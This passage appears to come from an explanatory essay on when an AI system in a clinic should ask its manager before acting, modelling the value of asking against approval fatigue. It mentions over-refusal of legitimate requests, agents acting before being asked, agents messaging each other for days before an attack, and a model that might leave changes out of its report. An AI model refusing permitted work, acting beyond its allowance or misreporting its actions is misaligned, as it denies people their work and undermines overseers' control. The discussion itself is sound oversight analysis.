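Reporting is easy to justify, since it gives the manager information she needs and leaves the decision to her. Moving the vaccines is harder to justify because the spare refrigerator may be unreliable or already in use. If the manager doesn't answer and the vaccines will last only another three and a half hours, waiting could do more harm than moving them. She could decide in advance that the system may have stock moved if nobody answers within 20 minutes, as long as it tells her immediately.

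The system can keep patients from getting a spoiled dose by having someone label the vaccines and set them aside, which staff can reverse if the vaccines turn out to be usable. Waiting for the manager to decide whether to discard them then does little harm, while throwing them away could destroy good stock or the evidence for an insurance claim.

Article 14 might not apply here, because watching a refrigerator probably would not make the system high-risk. But the Act's list of high-risk uses includes monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour, so Article 14 could apply if the clinic also used the system to assess the two colleagues in the staff dispute.

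### The costs of asking and of staying silent

If asking were free, the system could simply ask about everything. But each request takes some of the manager's time, and too many requests make her less likely to read the next one properly. In the vaccine example from the off-switch game, discarding the vaccines without asking had an average value of 4, and asking someone who always judged correctly had a value of 8. Suppose the manager judges correctly whenever she reads a request properly, which she does with probability a, and approves the rest automatically. Automatic approval gives the same result as not asking, so:

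value of asking = 8a + 4(1 − a) = 4 + 4a

If she reads 90% of requests properly, asking adds 3.6 to the value of acting alone. If weeks of trivial requests reduce this to 20%, asking adds only 0.8. An interruption that takes up time worth 1 to her was worthwhile at first but no longer is, even though the vaccine decision is just as important as before. Trivial requests therefore do harm beyond the time they take, because they make her less likely to read later, more important ones properly. Feng and colleagues warn that bored users may approve everything. In that extreme case, a is zero and her approval adds nothing.

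Staying silent can do much more harm. If the clinic's system reports problems only when asked, it may let the vaccines spoil while it works perfectly on the booking software. In the Hugging Face incident, agents were exchanging messages for more than two days before the main attack began. A clear warning to a person during that time might have allowed OpenAI to prevent the attack.

Measurements of proactive assistants suggest that even good models make both kinds of mistake, though Pei and colleagues found that people more often rejected a response because it acted too early or went too far. When developers try to reduce one kind of mistake, they can increase the other. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 took fewer risks on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6. In cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably, but it also more often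 refused requests it should have accepted. OpenAI deliberately made the first safeguards for its long-horizon model conservative and has since adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but it gives no figures for how often they interrupted people.

People can ease the trade-off by choosing which actions need approval. Suppose the clinic's system makes 40 requests a day, 36 of them for changes to its own working schedule that staff could easily reverse. The manager could let it make those changes alone and send her a list each evening. She would then have only four requests to consider and would be more likely to read the one about the vaccines. But she would depend on the list being accurate, and a model with GPT-6.1 Astra's faults might leave out the changes she most needed to see.
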